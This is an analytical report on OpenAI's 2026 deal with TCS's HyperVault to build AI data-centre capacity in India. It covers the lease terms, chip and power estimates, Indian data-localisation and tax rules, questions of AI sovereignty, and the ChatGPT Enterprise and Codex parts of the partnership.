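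In September Kim Kyung-hoon, the head of OpenAI's Korean office, admitted the project was taking longer than expected. Kim said the data centre the partners had in mind in October 2025 was somewhat different from what OpenAI needed a year later, because the technology had moved so fast (안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려*). The partners were still discussing it.

| Country | Announced capacity | Local partner | Owner of the chips | Status in late 2026 |
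|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 1 GW, with 200 MW due in 2026 | G42 | Probably G42 | Under construction; nothing running in mid-November |
| Norway | 230 MW, perhaps 520 MW later | Nscale and Aker | Probably Nscale | Under construction, mainly for Microsoft |
| United Kingdom | 8,000 chips, perhaps 31,000 later | Nscale | Not disclosed | Paused in April |
| South Korea | Two sites of 20 MW | Samsung SDS and SK Telecom | Not disclosed | Still under discussion in September |

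W.Media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* (2026) also lists Argentina among the countries with an announced Stargate project, but OpenAI had signed only a letter of intent there, with an energy company, in October 2025.

### Why India

In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was looking for local partners for a data centre of at least 1 gigawatt in India. By then OpenAI had registered a company in India and announced an office in New Delhi. Its deal with TCS in February 2026 starts at 100 megawatts, a tenth of the minimum Bloomberg reported.

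India's most obvious attraction is its number of users. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide in October 2025 and 100 million in India in February 2026, roughly an eighth of the worldwide figure. Indian users may bring in a much smaller share of revenue. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a subscription in India, ChatGPT Go, at Rs 399 a month (less than $5), and in November it began giving new subscribers a free year.

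Spread evenly across 100 million weekly users, the first phase's 100 megawatts would give each person one watt around the clock, or 24 watt-hours a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours in June 2025. At that rate, the first phase could answer about 70 queries a day from each user, far more than most people ask. Longer reasoning and software agents use much more electricity per task, which reduces this margin. Still, ordinary chat would not use all 100 megawatts, so OpenAI must expect heavier use, probably by businesses.

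When OpenAI announced the deal, its Indian business customers already included the streaming service JioHotstar, the payments companies PhonePe and Pine Labs, the travel site MakeMyTrip, and HCLTech, a direct competitor of TCS. It also planned to open offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru in 2026.

OpenAI also cited lower latency, meaning a shorter delay before data arrives, as a reason to run its models in India. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip between Mumbai and the eastern United States, about 12,500 kilometres away, takes at least 125 milliseconds. A server near Mumbai would remove nearly all of that delay, which is a modest gain. Someone who waits several seconds for a written answer would hardly notice, but a voice conversation would feel smoother, and an agent that makes hundreds of short requests in a row would finish sooner.

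Abu Dhabi would work almost as well for this purpose. It is about 2,000 kilometres from Mumbai, and a signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel there and back. OpenAI advertised the Emirati cluster as able to serve people within 2,000 miles, a range that covers most of India.

OpenAI wants government work and other sensitive workloads, and some of those customers must keep their data in India or prefer to. This is the strongest of its stated reasons, since no data centre in Abu Dhabi or elsewhere abroad can meet that demand, however fast the connection. The Iranian attacks have since added another reason not to serve India from the Gulf, but they came after OpenAI announced the deal in February and cannot have influenced it.

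### How often announced capacity gets built

None of the four foreign projects in the table had confirmed computing capacity in operation by mid-November 2026. That alone proves little, because the oldest project was only 18 months old and TCS expects a single building to take about that long. More significantly, OpenAI dropped its direct role in Norway about nine months after announcing it and paused the British project after seven. The UAE is the only location where a partner is visibly building capacity that OpenAI still expects to use. Four cases are too few to calculate a meaningful rate, but they show that OpenAI's name on a project is weak evidence that it will become the tenant.

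The American sites have done better, but all of the 0.6 gigawatts that Epoch AI found running in April 2026 was in Abilene, where construction began in the second quarter of 2024, before Stargate existed. OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and moved that capacity to other sites.

When OpenAI leaves a site, another company often takes its place. Microsoft took the land next to Abilene and the capacity in Narvik, and Google is taking over an Nscale data centre in London, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. That should reassure HyperVault, which hoped from the beginning to attract hyperscalers. But hyperscalers also withdraw from deals. In October 2026 Microsoft confirmed that it had pulled out of a British data centre deal with Nscale (BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre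 deal with a U.K. startup* (2026)).

OpenAI made a firmer commitment in India than in Norway or Britain. It said it "will become the first customer" of HyperVault, whereas in Norway it welcomed an opportunity and in Britain it said it would explore one. OpenAI also has more users in India than in Norway and Britain combined, since those two countries have fewer than 80 million inhabitants in total. And TCS can pay its share of the construction from its own cash, which would be harder for Nscale, a start-up.

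The Indian arrangement is also less political than the offer of May 2025. OpenAI announced it at a summit in Delhi and praised the government's support, but its partner is a private conglomerate, and OpenAI did not mention a national start-up fund or any Indian investment in American sites. A change of government or a dispute between Delhi and Washington would therefore do less direct damage than in the UAE, where the chips were part of a deal between states. But no state has promised to rescue the Indian project if OpenAI or TCS loses interest.

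HyperVault is in one respect more exposed than Nscale was, because it will mostly wait for its customer to commit before it builds. Nscale had begun preparing the ground in Narvik before OpenAI decided against a lease, so Microsoft could take over a half-built site. If OpenAI left early, TCS would lose little money, but India would probably be left with an empty plot. If OpenAI's requirements changed during the 18 months of construction, as they did in Korea within a year, HyperVault could end up with a building designed for equipment OpenAI no longer wants.

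## What OpenAI and TCS agreed in February 2026

HyperVault's share of that risk depends on what OpenAI has promised to pay for. Neither company has published the contract, so the evidence consists of leaks about the talks, two press releases and a few later remarks by TCS executives.

### From 500 megawatts to 100

Reports of the talks appeared in early December 2025, about two weeks after TPG invested in HyperVault. The Economic Times, an Indian business daily, based its story on unnamed sources. According to Northeast Herald's *Sam Altman is betting big on India!*, which relayed the story, OpenAI was in advanced talks to lease at least 500 megawatts to train and run its models in India. In return, TCS would get access to the models to build software agents for its clients. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI, TCS Explore India AI Compute Partnership* described the lease as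 close to final.

Other sources were more cautious. On the evening of 4 December, Business Standard's *TCS eyes tieups with Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, Google for data-centre biz* reported that the talks with OpenAI were at an early stage. TCS was also negotiating with the four companies in the headline and was close to signing with Microsoft and Google. Those talks were about products the companies would develop together for business customers, not about renting a building. The sources expected the deals to close within about a quarter.

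Before TCS, OpenAI had approached the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries. The two negotiated earlier in 2025 but could not agree on commercial terms, according to Kanchwala (2025) in *OpenAI, TCS In Advanced Talks For Landmark AI Partnership In India*. Reliance then expanded its work with Google and Meta, including plans for a 1-gigawatt site in Gujarat, according to Hsiao in *OpenAI reportedly in talks with TCS to build AI data infrastructure*.

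Eleven weeks after the leaks, OpenAI and TCS announced a first phase of 100 megawatts, a fifth of the reported minimum. Neither company has explained the difference. The sources may have been describing a longer-term ambition, and the companies had agreed on only the first part by February. That would fit HyperVault's planned phases of 100 to 200 megawatts. Or OpenAI may have decided it wanted less capacity, as it did soon afterwards in Norway and Britain.

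### Two statements, a day apart

OpenAI announced the deal at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi. TCS issued its own press release the next day. The two companies described the data centre part of the deal differently.

| | OpenAI, 18 February | TCS, 19 February |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's role | HyperVault's first customer | HyperVault's partner in developing AI infrastructure |
| First phase | 100 MW | 100 MW |
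| Expansion | "potential to scale to 1 gigawatt over time" | "an option to scale to 1 GW" |
| Duration | Not given | "multi-year" |
| Stargate | The deal is part of it | Not mentioned |
| Purpose | To run OpenAI's models in India, including for government work | "next-generation AI workloads" |

In OpenAI's version of his quotation, Sam Altman also speaks of India helping to shape "how democratic AI is adopted at scale", a phrase missing from TCS's version. "Democratic AI" was part of OpenAI's pitch to foreign governments. TCS wants to rent space to OpenAI's competitors too, so it had little reason to repeat the slogan or the Stargate name.

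The news agency PTI called the project "scalable to 1 gigawatt" in Rediff's *TCS & OpenAI Partner for 100MW AI Infrastructure*. That wording obscures the most important difference between the two statements, which is whether anyone has a right to the other 900 megawatts.

### Commitment, option or aspiration

A firm lease for 100 megawatts would commit HyperVault to handing over working data halls by an agreed date, and HyperVault would usually owe compensation if it was late. The lease would also commit OpenAI to paying rent on the full 100 megawatts once the halls were handed over.

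If OpenAI held an option on the remaining 900 megawatts, it could choose whether to take that capacity, and HyperVault would have to supply it on agreed terms if asked. To be enforceable, an option needs a deadline and either a price or a formula for one. Landlords often charge for options because they have to keep land and grid capacity free for a tenant who may never use them. A right of first refusal is weaker because OpenAI could not require HyperVault to build new halls. HyperVault would only have to offer them to OpenAI before letting them to anyone else.

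If "potential to scale" is an accurate description, neither company is committed to going beyond 100 megawatts. OpenAI could stop there, and HyperVault could lease its remaining capacity to another customer, such as Microsoft.

So TCS used the stronger word, even though an option would normally bind TCS, as the landlord. It did not specify who holds the option. A full option for OpenAI would reserve the entire gigawatt that TCS planned in October 2025, but on the results call of 9 April 2026, Aarthi Subramanian, the chief operating officer, spoke of "similar conversations" about capacity with other AI developers and hyperscalers (TCS's *Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference Call* (2026)). OpenAI is therefore more likely to have a right of first refusal, or an option on one phase at a time. TCS may also have used "option" loosely, since the two companies did not align their statements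 closely. They even gave different figures for how many Tata employees would get ChatGPT.

Subramanian's wording changed during that call. In her prepared remarks she repeated the phrase "option to scale to 1 GW". Later, answering Yogesh Aggarwal of HSBC, she spoke of "a committed capacity of 100 MW" and an "opportunity" to reach 1 gigawatt. "Committed" is the firmest description of the first phase that either company has given in public, while "opportunity" is close to OpenAI's "potential". The 100 megawatts are therefore probably firm, and the rest is not.

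TCS's order book also gives a reason for some doubt about the first phase. Suppose 100 megawatts cost $670 million to build and HyperVault earns 15% of that each year, the low end of what Samir Seksaria, the finance chief, hoped for. OpenAI would then pay at least $100 million a year, or $1 billion over ten years. In its July *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026), TCS calls its $800 million contract with the Swedish manufacturer SKF a "mega deal". By that standard, a ten-year OpenAI lease would be one too. But the three mega deals TCS reported for January to March 2026 were with Marks & Spencer, a British telecoms operator and an American pharmacy chain. The evidence is weak, because TCS may count HyperVault's leases separately from its IT contracts, or the lease may be shorter than ten years.

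### The missing terms

The February statements left out most of what a lender would want to know:

- The price. The $100 million a year above is only an estimate from construction costs.
- The length of the contract. "Multi-year" could mean three years or fifteen, and a bank will lend far more against fifteen.
- The site. TCS has since acquired land in several places without linking any of it to OpenAI. W.Media's *TCS adds Anakapalli and Pune sites to fuel its data center push* cited the partnership as one sign that TCS would use its Anakapalli land for a data centre, but this was the outlet's inference.
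- The start date, for construction or for rent.
- The minimum payment, which determines what OpenAI owes if it uses less than 100 megawatts or leaves early.
- The owner and make of the chips.

Later disclosures have filled none of these gaps. In April Subramanian said that discussions with hyperscalers and AI developers had moved on to "site due diligence, and commercial structuring", so TCS was still working out locations and prices with at least some prospective tenants. She didn't say whether OpenAI was one of them.

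In the annual report for the year to March 2026, chief executive K Krithivasan wrote that HyperVault had "secured customer commitments", but did not name the customers there (TCS's *Letter from CEO*). The report also describes OpenAI as the anchor customer for the first 100 megawatts, according to INDmoney's *TCS's ₹70,000 Crore AI Data Centre Bet*. On the July call, Krithivasan said HyperVault's partnerships had helped TCS win two very large IT services contracts, but gave no news of OpenAI's building. Nobody on either call asked about the terms of the lease. In September, TCS added only that the phases of the Hyderabad campus would depend on "technology requirements" as well as demand, according to The Pioneer's *TCS's HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026).

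TCS had disclosed much more about its terms with TPG than about those with OpenAI. Landlords normally keep a customer's rent secret, especially while negotiating with that customer's rivals. A start date or contract length would reveal less than the rent.

### The agreement with AMD

On 16 February, two days before OpenAI's announcement, TCS announced that HyperVault would work with the American chipmaker AMD on a design for AI racks. They would base it on Helios, AMD's competitor to Nvidia's NVL72. Helios combines AMD's MI455X processors with the company's own central processors, network cards and software. The two companies also planned a blueprint for data centres of up to 200 megawatts, and would work with hyperscalers and AI companies to build faster in India. They did not announce a chip order, a customer or a site.

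OpenAI's 100 megawatts may run on AMD chips, but the evidence is circumstantial. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD processors over several years, starting in the second half of 2026 with the generation that includes the MI455X. The 100-megawatt first phase would also fit within a 200-megawatt blueprint.

But TCS and AMD did not name OpenAI, and OpenAI did not mention AMD when it announced the Indian deal. Business Today's *TCS partners with OpenAI to build AI infrastructure; stock up 2%* described the AMD collaboration as separate, and Subramanian listed it separately in April. OpenAI also buys Nvidia chips on a large scale and has been developing its own chips with Broadcom. AMD could plausibly supply the Indian site, but nothing published connects the two deals.

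The AMD agreement is also odd for a colocation business, since a landlord does not need to help design its tenant's racks. HyperVault may want halls ready for Helios so that a customer can move in quickly. Or it may be preparing to own computers one day, as TCS hints on HyperVault's product page.

### How many chips 100 megawatts can power

HyperVault plans for racks that draw more than 160 kilowatts each, according to New Kerala's *TCS Scales Up 'Human+AI' Strategy as Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerates*. Suppose that the 100 megawatts are IT load, that all of it goes to racks drawing exactly 160 kilowatts, and that each rack holds 72 processors, as both Helios and the NVL72 do:

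100,000 kilowatts ÷ 160 kilowatts = 625 racks

625 racks × 72 = 45,000 processors

At the NVL72's 130 kilowatts, the same supply would power about 770 racks. Both counts ignore storage and network equipment. If the 100 megawatts cover the whole facility, the 77 megawatts left for the computers would power about 480 of the 160-kilowatt racks, or about 35,000 processors.

Newer racks draw more power, so the same supply supports fewer of them. Foxconn estimates that one gigawatt can support 3,557 Vera Rubin racks, or 281 kilowatts per rack, including each rack's share of the power used elsewhere on the site. At that rate, 100 megawatts would support about 356 racks and 25,600 processors. Each processor does far more work than its predecessors, so OpenAI would still get more computing from the same supply. A chip count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the chip model, which neither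 company has disclosed.

OpenAI's largest operating site in the United States, in Abilene, had about 600 megawatts running in April 2026, six times the first phase in India. Abilene is planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts across eight buildings, an average of 150 megawatts each, so the first Indian phase equals about two thirds of one Abilene building. At a full gigawatt, the Indian capacity would nearly match that planned for the whole Abilene campus.

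### Training or inference

One hundred megawatts would be enough to train a capable model. Nvidia's 2025 generation of processors can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If 45,000 of them ran at 35% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they would perform

45,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The Indian site could perform about 15 times as many in three months.

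Still, OpenAI probably wants the site mainly for inference, which is running finished models for users. It promised that its models would "run securely in India" with lower latency, and did not mention training there. Low latency doesn't help the main training run, because no user is waiting for an answer. OpenAI also has a larger cluster in Abilene, which suits big training runs better because the chips in a run must constantly exchange results. The December reports did mention training, but they concerned a site at least five times as large. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Becomes First Customer of TCS Data Centre Business* described Stargate as serving both training and inference, but that applies to the programme as a whole.

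The two uses also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it based on how well it does. Generating those attempts is the same kind of work as answering users, and a developer can spread it over several sites. OpenAI could therefore use its Indian chips for training at night, when fewer people in India need them.

### How investors reacted

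TCS shares rose as much as 2% on the morning of 19 February, to about Rs 2,748, and headlines attributed the rise to OpenAI. Other Indian IT shares were also rising, and by 1:16 pm TCS's gain had shrunk to 0.1%, according to HDFC Sky's *TCS advances AI push with OpenAI partnership* (2026). The stock had fallen 14% in a month and 28% in a year, according to Ventura Securities' *Tata Consultancy Services share price jumps 2% after OpenAI partnership announcement*.

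The 2% rise was too large for the lease alone to explain. TCS has about 3.6 billion shares, so a gain of Rs 54 per share added roughly Rs 19,500 crore, or $2.1 billion, to the company's value. That is about three times what a 100-megawatt building would cost, and TCS owns only part of HyperVault. The gain remaining in the early afternoon was worth about $100 million, which is more plausible for one lease but too small to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading.

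On the April call, analysts asked mostly about growth, margins and AI's effect on IT services. Subramanian made the "committed capacity" remark in response to Aggarwal's question about TCS's partnerships with AI developers, especially OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

Seksaria said on the same call that spending on partnerships, including those with OpenAI, AMD and ServiceNow, and on extra sales and marketing had already reduced TCS's operating margin by half a percentage point. That was about Rs 350 crore for the quarter to March.

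## Indian data and tax rules, and the claim of sovereign AI

### Storing data in India and processing it there

OpenAI says HyperVault's capacity will let its models handle "mission-critical and government workloads" inside India. Customers with such work may need only to store their prompts, files and answers in India, or they may also need the model to process them there. For example, a hospital that keeps its records in Mumbai but sends them to a model in Texas to be summarized stores its data in India but processes it abroad.

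OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* describes two separate options. Data residency determines where OpenAI stores a customer's content, and inference residency determines where its AI chips process that content. Billing details and login records can leave the region under either option. Even with inference residency, ordinary processors outside the region may extract the text from an uploaded PDF, so the document's contents can still be sent abroad.

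Many businesses can accept that. Tyagi, an analyst quoted in *OpenAI expands data residency for enterprise customers*, estimated that local storage alone removes 70% to 80% of regulated companies' compliance difficulties. But Tyagi expected defence and government agencies to remain cautious as long as data was processed abroad.

Indian customers had the storage option nine months before the HyperVault deal. According to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Asia* (2025), the company launched it on 7 May 2025 for ChatGPT's business and education plans and for its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Local processing came later, and as of a January 2026 update to *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), OpenAI offered it to ChatGPT business customers only in the United States and Europe.

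Amazon was the first to offer local processing of OpenAI's models in India. On 18 August 2026 it began running GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna in its own data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026). Amazon named the public sector and financial services among the intended customers.

Business Standard's *OpenAI to process API data, run AI inference locally for Indian companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI added processing in India to its API on 12 November, starting with GPT-6 Luna. Makhana Mornings' *OpenAI’s India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026) says that customers must have an agreement under which OpenAI does not retain their data, and that they cannot use the tools OpenAI hosts alongside the model. The option does not cover ChatGPT.

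OpenAI did not disclose which data centre runs GPT-6 Luna in India. It is almost certainly not HyperVault's, since neither company has reported any OpenAI computers running there. OpenAI can therefore already offer local processing without TCS. HyperVault could add enough capacity to serve more customers and run more models, including the "most advanced models" that OpenAI promised in February.

### What Indian law requires

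India has no general rule that personal data must stay in the country. According to SFLC.in's *DPDP Rules, 2025*, Section 16 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows transfers to any country the government has not restricted, but stricter sector-specific laws take precedence. Rule 15 of the 2025 rules keeps the same principle, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*.

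Rule 13 could be much stricter for some organisations. It applies to "significant data fiduciaries", which the government designates based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of the personal data they handle. The government may specify categories of data that these organisations must not transfer out of India, along with traffic data about its movement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*. Until it does, the rule does not require any data to stay in the country. Storing the specified data in India would not be enough to comply, because sending it in a prompt to a foreign server is a transfer. The rule takes effect on 13 May 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *India’s Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*. If the government applied it to medical or bank records,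 demand for local processing could rise quickly.

Payment companies already have to store full transaction details only in India under an April 2018 order from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, with an exception for the foreign part of a cross-border payment. The bank's 2019 guidance allows them to process payments abroad if they delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. Business Standard describes the central bank as requiring local processing too, which goes further than that guidance. For OpenAI's customers PhonePe and Pine Labs, the order matters whenever a prompt contains transaction records. It is less clear whether the guidance also allows an AI model abroad to analyse payments after they are made, so a cautious company would keep that work in India.

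Government departments use their own cloud, MeghRaj, which draws on approved outside providers, according to PIB's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026). The electronics ministry's guidelines on cloud contracts require those providers to keep all services and data in India. Procurement terms, rather than a statute, therefore make local hosting compulsory for the government work OpenAI wants. Leasing a hall from HyperVault would probably not be enough to qualify, because the ministry approves cloud services, not just buildings. OpenAI would need its own approval or would have to sell through an approved provider.

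| Rule | What must be in India | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 act, section 16, and rule 15 | Nothing, unless the government restricts transfers | Permits hosting abroad |
| Rule 13, from May 2027 | Storage and processing of data the government specifies | Can compel local hosting |
| Central bank's payment data order | Storage of transaction details | Compels local storage |
| Government cloud terms | Storage and processing | Compel local hosting for departments that buy on these terms |
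| 2026 budget exemption | The data centre that the foreign company uses | Encourages local hosting |

### The tax exemption

The Union Budget of 1 February 2026 offered foreign companies a tax exemption for using Indian data centres. It came 17 days before OpenAI announced its deal, but the press had reported the talks with TCS two months earlier, so the exemption cannot have prompted them.

Foreign cloud companies had long worried that using Indian data centres would make them taxable in India, according to Business Today's *Govt clarifies data centre tax holiday, sets conditions for foreign cloud firms* (2026). *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026) cites a 2018 ruling that gave them reason to worry. The tax authority held that processing equipment on Indian customers' premises was at the disposal of Mastercard's Asian company, even though an Indian subsidiary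 owned the equipment.

The exemption runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2047. It covers income that arises in India because a foreign company buys services from an Indian data centre. Parliament loosened the conditions in August, and the president approved the changes on 17 August, according to Eastern Mirror's *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President’s assent* (2026). The original clause, published by TaxGuru, and the amendments in TaxGuru's *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026 Proposes Key Changes* (2026) together leave these conditions:

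- The foreign company must not own or operate any of the data centre's physical infrastructure or resources.
- It must make all its sales to users in India through an Indian reseller, whose profits remain taxable.
- It must keep and file the information that the tax authorities ask for.
- An Indian company must operate the data centre, which it may own or lease. The government can add further conditions by rule.

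The government no longer has to approve each foreign company and data centre by name. HyperVault, as an Indian operator, looks likely to qualify.

The companies did not mention the exemption in their February statements, so OpenAI's position has to be inferred. If OpenAI brings its own chips, as a colocation tenant normally does, it will probably fail the ownership condition. The law includes servers, computers and storage among the resources a data centre uses to provide its services, so OpenAI's racks could well count. Vasudevan and colleagues note that the law does not define "own" or "operate" for colocation, and that a foreign company's own equipment could cause complications.

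OpenAI would have a better claim to the exemption if HyperVault or another Indian company owned the chips and rented them out. Even then, OpenAI could lose the exemption by controlling the chips too closely. Dani, Chowdhury and Kapoor warn in *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* that significant control over servers in India could give a foreign company a taxable presence there. But OpenAI has a strong reason to want that control, because it would help protect a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without OpenAI's permission.

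It is also uncertain how much income the exemption protects. Vasudevan and colleagues see a good case for exempting companies that resell computing, and a weaker one for subscription services that use Indian servers only in the background. By that reasoning, OpenAI's API sales would have a better claim than its ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI could also rent the capacity through its Indian subsidiary, but the subsidiary would pay normal Indian tax because the exemption is only for foreign companies.

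### Is it sovereign?

OpenAI describes the HyperVault deal as part of "India's sovereign AI infrastructure". The argument for calling it sovereign is mainly about location. An Indian company will run the building, Indian courts and regulators will have authority over it, and customers' data can stay in the country. Business Standard's *From data localisation to AI localisation* (2026) likewise describes processing inside India as a new layer of AI sovereignty.

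The Indian government has also backed a more demanding version of sovereign AI. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build an Indian language model with publicly supported computing. Hosting OpenAI's models in India would not meet that aim, because OpenAI would still decide what they can do, what they cost and when to retire them. *OpenAI wants to make India central*, an article reposted by Infinity Compliance, raised a similar concern about popular AI models, even when they run and store data locally.

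American law is a further difficulty, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. OpenAI would face the same problem in India. The best reply is that OpenAI cannot hand over data it has not kept, and its November option requires an agreement not to retain customers' data. This agreement protects past queries much better than it protects stored files.

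A foreign supplier can also cut off a customer. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara sued in Delhi. The case supports both sides, because Nayara suddenly lost tools it depended on but could sue in an Indian court.

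Customers can reduce this risk by using more than one supplier. Anthropic's Claude gained an Indian data residency option in August 2026, according to Shinde's *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (2026). But Anthropic is American too, so customers who switch to Claude are still exposed to American law and policy. An Indian model, or one whose weights anyone can download, would offer more protection but might perform worse.

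The American government can restrict the chips as well. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before the caps took effect. A similar rule in the future could block replacement chips and later phases of HyperVault, but it would not turn off chips already installed.

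Control therefore differs from layer to layer, as does what India would have left if OpenAI withdrew:

| Layer | Who controls it | What India would have if OpenAI left |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | HyperVault, under TCS's control, with TPG as a minority investor | A site that HyperVault could let to someone else |
| Power | Indian utilities and regulators | The same supply |
| Chips | Owner undisclosed; probably an American design | Working chips, if an Indian company owned them |
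| Model | OpenAI | Nothing, unless another model replaced it |
| Data | Customers, under Indian law, with OpenAI also subject to American law | The customers' own copies |

"Sovereign" fairly describes the land and the power supply, and partly the data, but not OpenAI's models. India could not keep the models running at the site if OpenAI or the US government decided to shut them off, although it could order OpenAI to stop running them there.

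The contract could make the most difference at the chip layer. If HyperVault owned the chips, it could run an Indian or open-weight model on them after OpenAI left, and OpenAI would have a better claim to the tax exemption. But HyperVault would then take on the costs and risks that the tenant bears under colocation.

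## ChatGPT, Codex and joint sales: the rest of the Tata partnership

The rest of OpenAI and the Tata Group's February 2026 announcement covers software, sales and training. These parts did not have to wait for land or a substation, and they affect the IT services business, which earns nearly all of TCS's money.

### What the companies promised

Tata employees would get ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large organisations. TCS's programmers would also use Codex, OpenAI's software agent, which can read and change a company's code, test the changes and submit them for human review. OpenAI wrote that TCS intended to "standardize" software development across its teams with Codex, while TCS promised only that it would use Codex to improve its software engineering.

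The companies also planned to build AI agents for particular industries. OpenAI would supply the models, and TCS would contribute its industry knowledge, such as how an insurer handles a claim. TCS would also install OpenAI's products for customers worldwide and connect them to the customers' existing systems.

TCS would become the first organisation outside the United States to take part in OpenAI Certifications, a programme for practical AI skills. OpenAI didn't say whether TCS would use the courses to train its own staff, outsiders, or both.

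Only TCS mentioned the charitable part of the deal. It will work with the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, to train young Indians in AI and develop technology toolkits for charities. The aim is to improve the livelihoods of at least one million young people, but TCS didn't give a deadline or budget, or define an improved livelihood. A million people could finish a free online course fairly quickly, but raising their earnings would be much harder. Proving that the training caused the increase would be harder still, since many young people's incomes rise anyway.

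### Several thousand or hundreds of thousands

OpenAI wrote that Tata planned to roll out ChatGPT Enterprise over several years, "starting with hundreds of thousands of TCS employees", but TCS wrote that "several thousand Tata Group employees" would get access. TCS had 584,519 employees at the end of March 2026, so even 200,000 licences would cover about a third of its workforce, while several thousand would cover about 1%.

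Both statements could be true if TCS was describing a first batch and OpenAI the eventual plan, but OpenAI used the word "starting", which ties the large number to the beginning of the rollout. TCS may instead have meant staff at other Tata companies, but then its press release left out the biggest part of the deal. Or someone may have dropped a word from "several hundred thousand". If so, the error was still on TCS's website in late November.

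The companies also had different reasons for choosing a number. OpenAI was promoting what it called one of the largest business deployments of AI in the world, while TCS's shareholders might have asked what hundreds of thousands of licences would cost.

Neither company seems to have said since how many employees have ChatGPT Enterprise. Aarthi Subramanian, TCS's chief operating officer, mentioned ChatGPT Enterprise for Tata staff on the April results call without giving a number, and nobody mentioned OpenAI on the July call. TCS has, however, given figures for competing products. The Pioneer's *Indian firms move from AI experimenting to core integration* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 TCS employees had Microsoft 365 Copilot by June, and TCS announced 50,000 licences for Anthropic's Claude the same month. If 200,000 employees already had ChatGPT Enterprise, TCS would probably have advertised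 that too. Most likely, the planned rollout is large but has started small.

The Copilot rollout may also have made ChatGPT less urgent for TCS. Both products draft documents and answer questions, and Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so many TCS employees may already use OpenAI's technology.

### Supplier, customer and sales channel

On TCS's April call, Yogesh Aggarwal of HSBC asked how partnerships with AI developers differed from those with software companies such as SAP. Under the older partnerships, an IT services firm learned to install a product and helped sell it. Subramanian said TCS wanted "360-degree partnerships", in which the AI developer could also rent capacity from HyperVault, TCS would use the developer's products itself, and the two would build industry products together.

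OpenAI and TCS therefore buy from each other and help each other find customers. How much money flows back to OpenAI depends on the disputed licence count. The price per licence is secret, but at an illustrative $20 a month, 5,000 licences would bring OpenAI $1.2 million a year and 200,000 would bring it $48 million. Construction costs suggest that OpenAI's rent for the first 100 megawatts would be at least $100 million a year, so the licence revenue could be anywhere from about 1% to nearly half of that minimum.

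Sales to other companies could matter far more than either sum. In April TCS had 66 clients that each paid it more than $100 million a year. It already runs many of their systems and knows who approves their spending. OpenAI needs this help because demand for Codex was growing faster than OpenAI could help companies adopt it, according to its *Scaling Codex to enterprises worldwide*. TCS earns fees for connecting the models to old databases, setting limits on what agents may do and checking their work. There is plenty of this work, since only 10% of respondents to a TCS survey published in November let AI act without human oversight.

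But OpenAI could also take some of this work from TCS. When it expanded the Codex partnerships in April, it also launched Codex Labs, which places OpenAI specialists inside customers' organisations to fit Codex into their systems (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI leans on global consultancies to expand Codex use in large companies*, 2026). TCS wants at least 1% of its staff, about 6,000 people, to work similarly, in small teams that go into a client and solve one problem. For now OpenAI has more demand than specialists. If that changes, it will have less reason to leave the most profitable projects to TCS.

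### Whether the software and data centre contracts are linked

Neither company has disclosed whether the contracts depend on each other. They could be linked by a rent discount in return for cheap licences, or by a clause letting OpenAI cancel the lease if Tata stopped buying its software.

The negotiations were probably linked. According to the leaks of December 2025, TCS would get access to OpenAI's models in return for the lease, and Subramanian presented HyperVault as a way to deepen such partnerships. A formal link is less likely, partly because of TPG. HyperVault, of which TPG owns up to 49%, collects the rent, while Tata companies pay for the licences. If HyperVault cut OpenAI's rent in exchange for cheaper ChatGPT licences, TPG would bear up to 49% of the lost rent and get none of the benefit. TPG's minority protections may well cover such deals.

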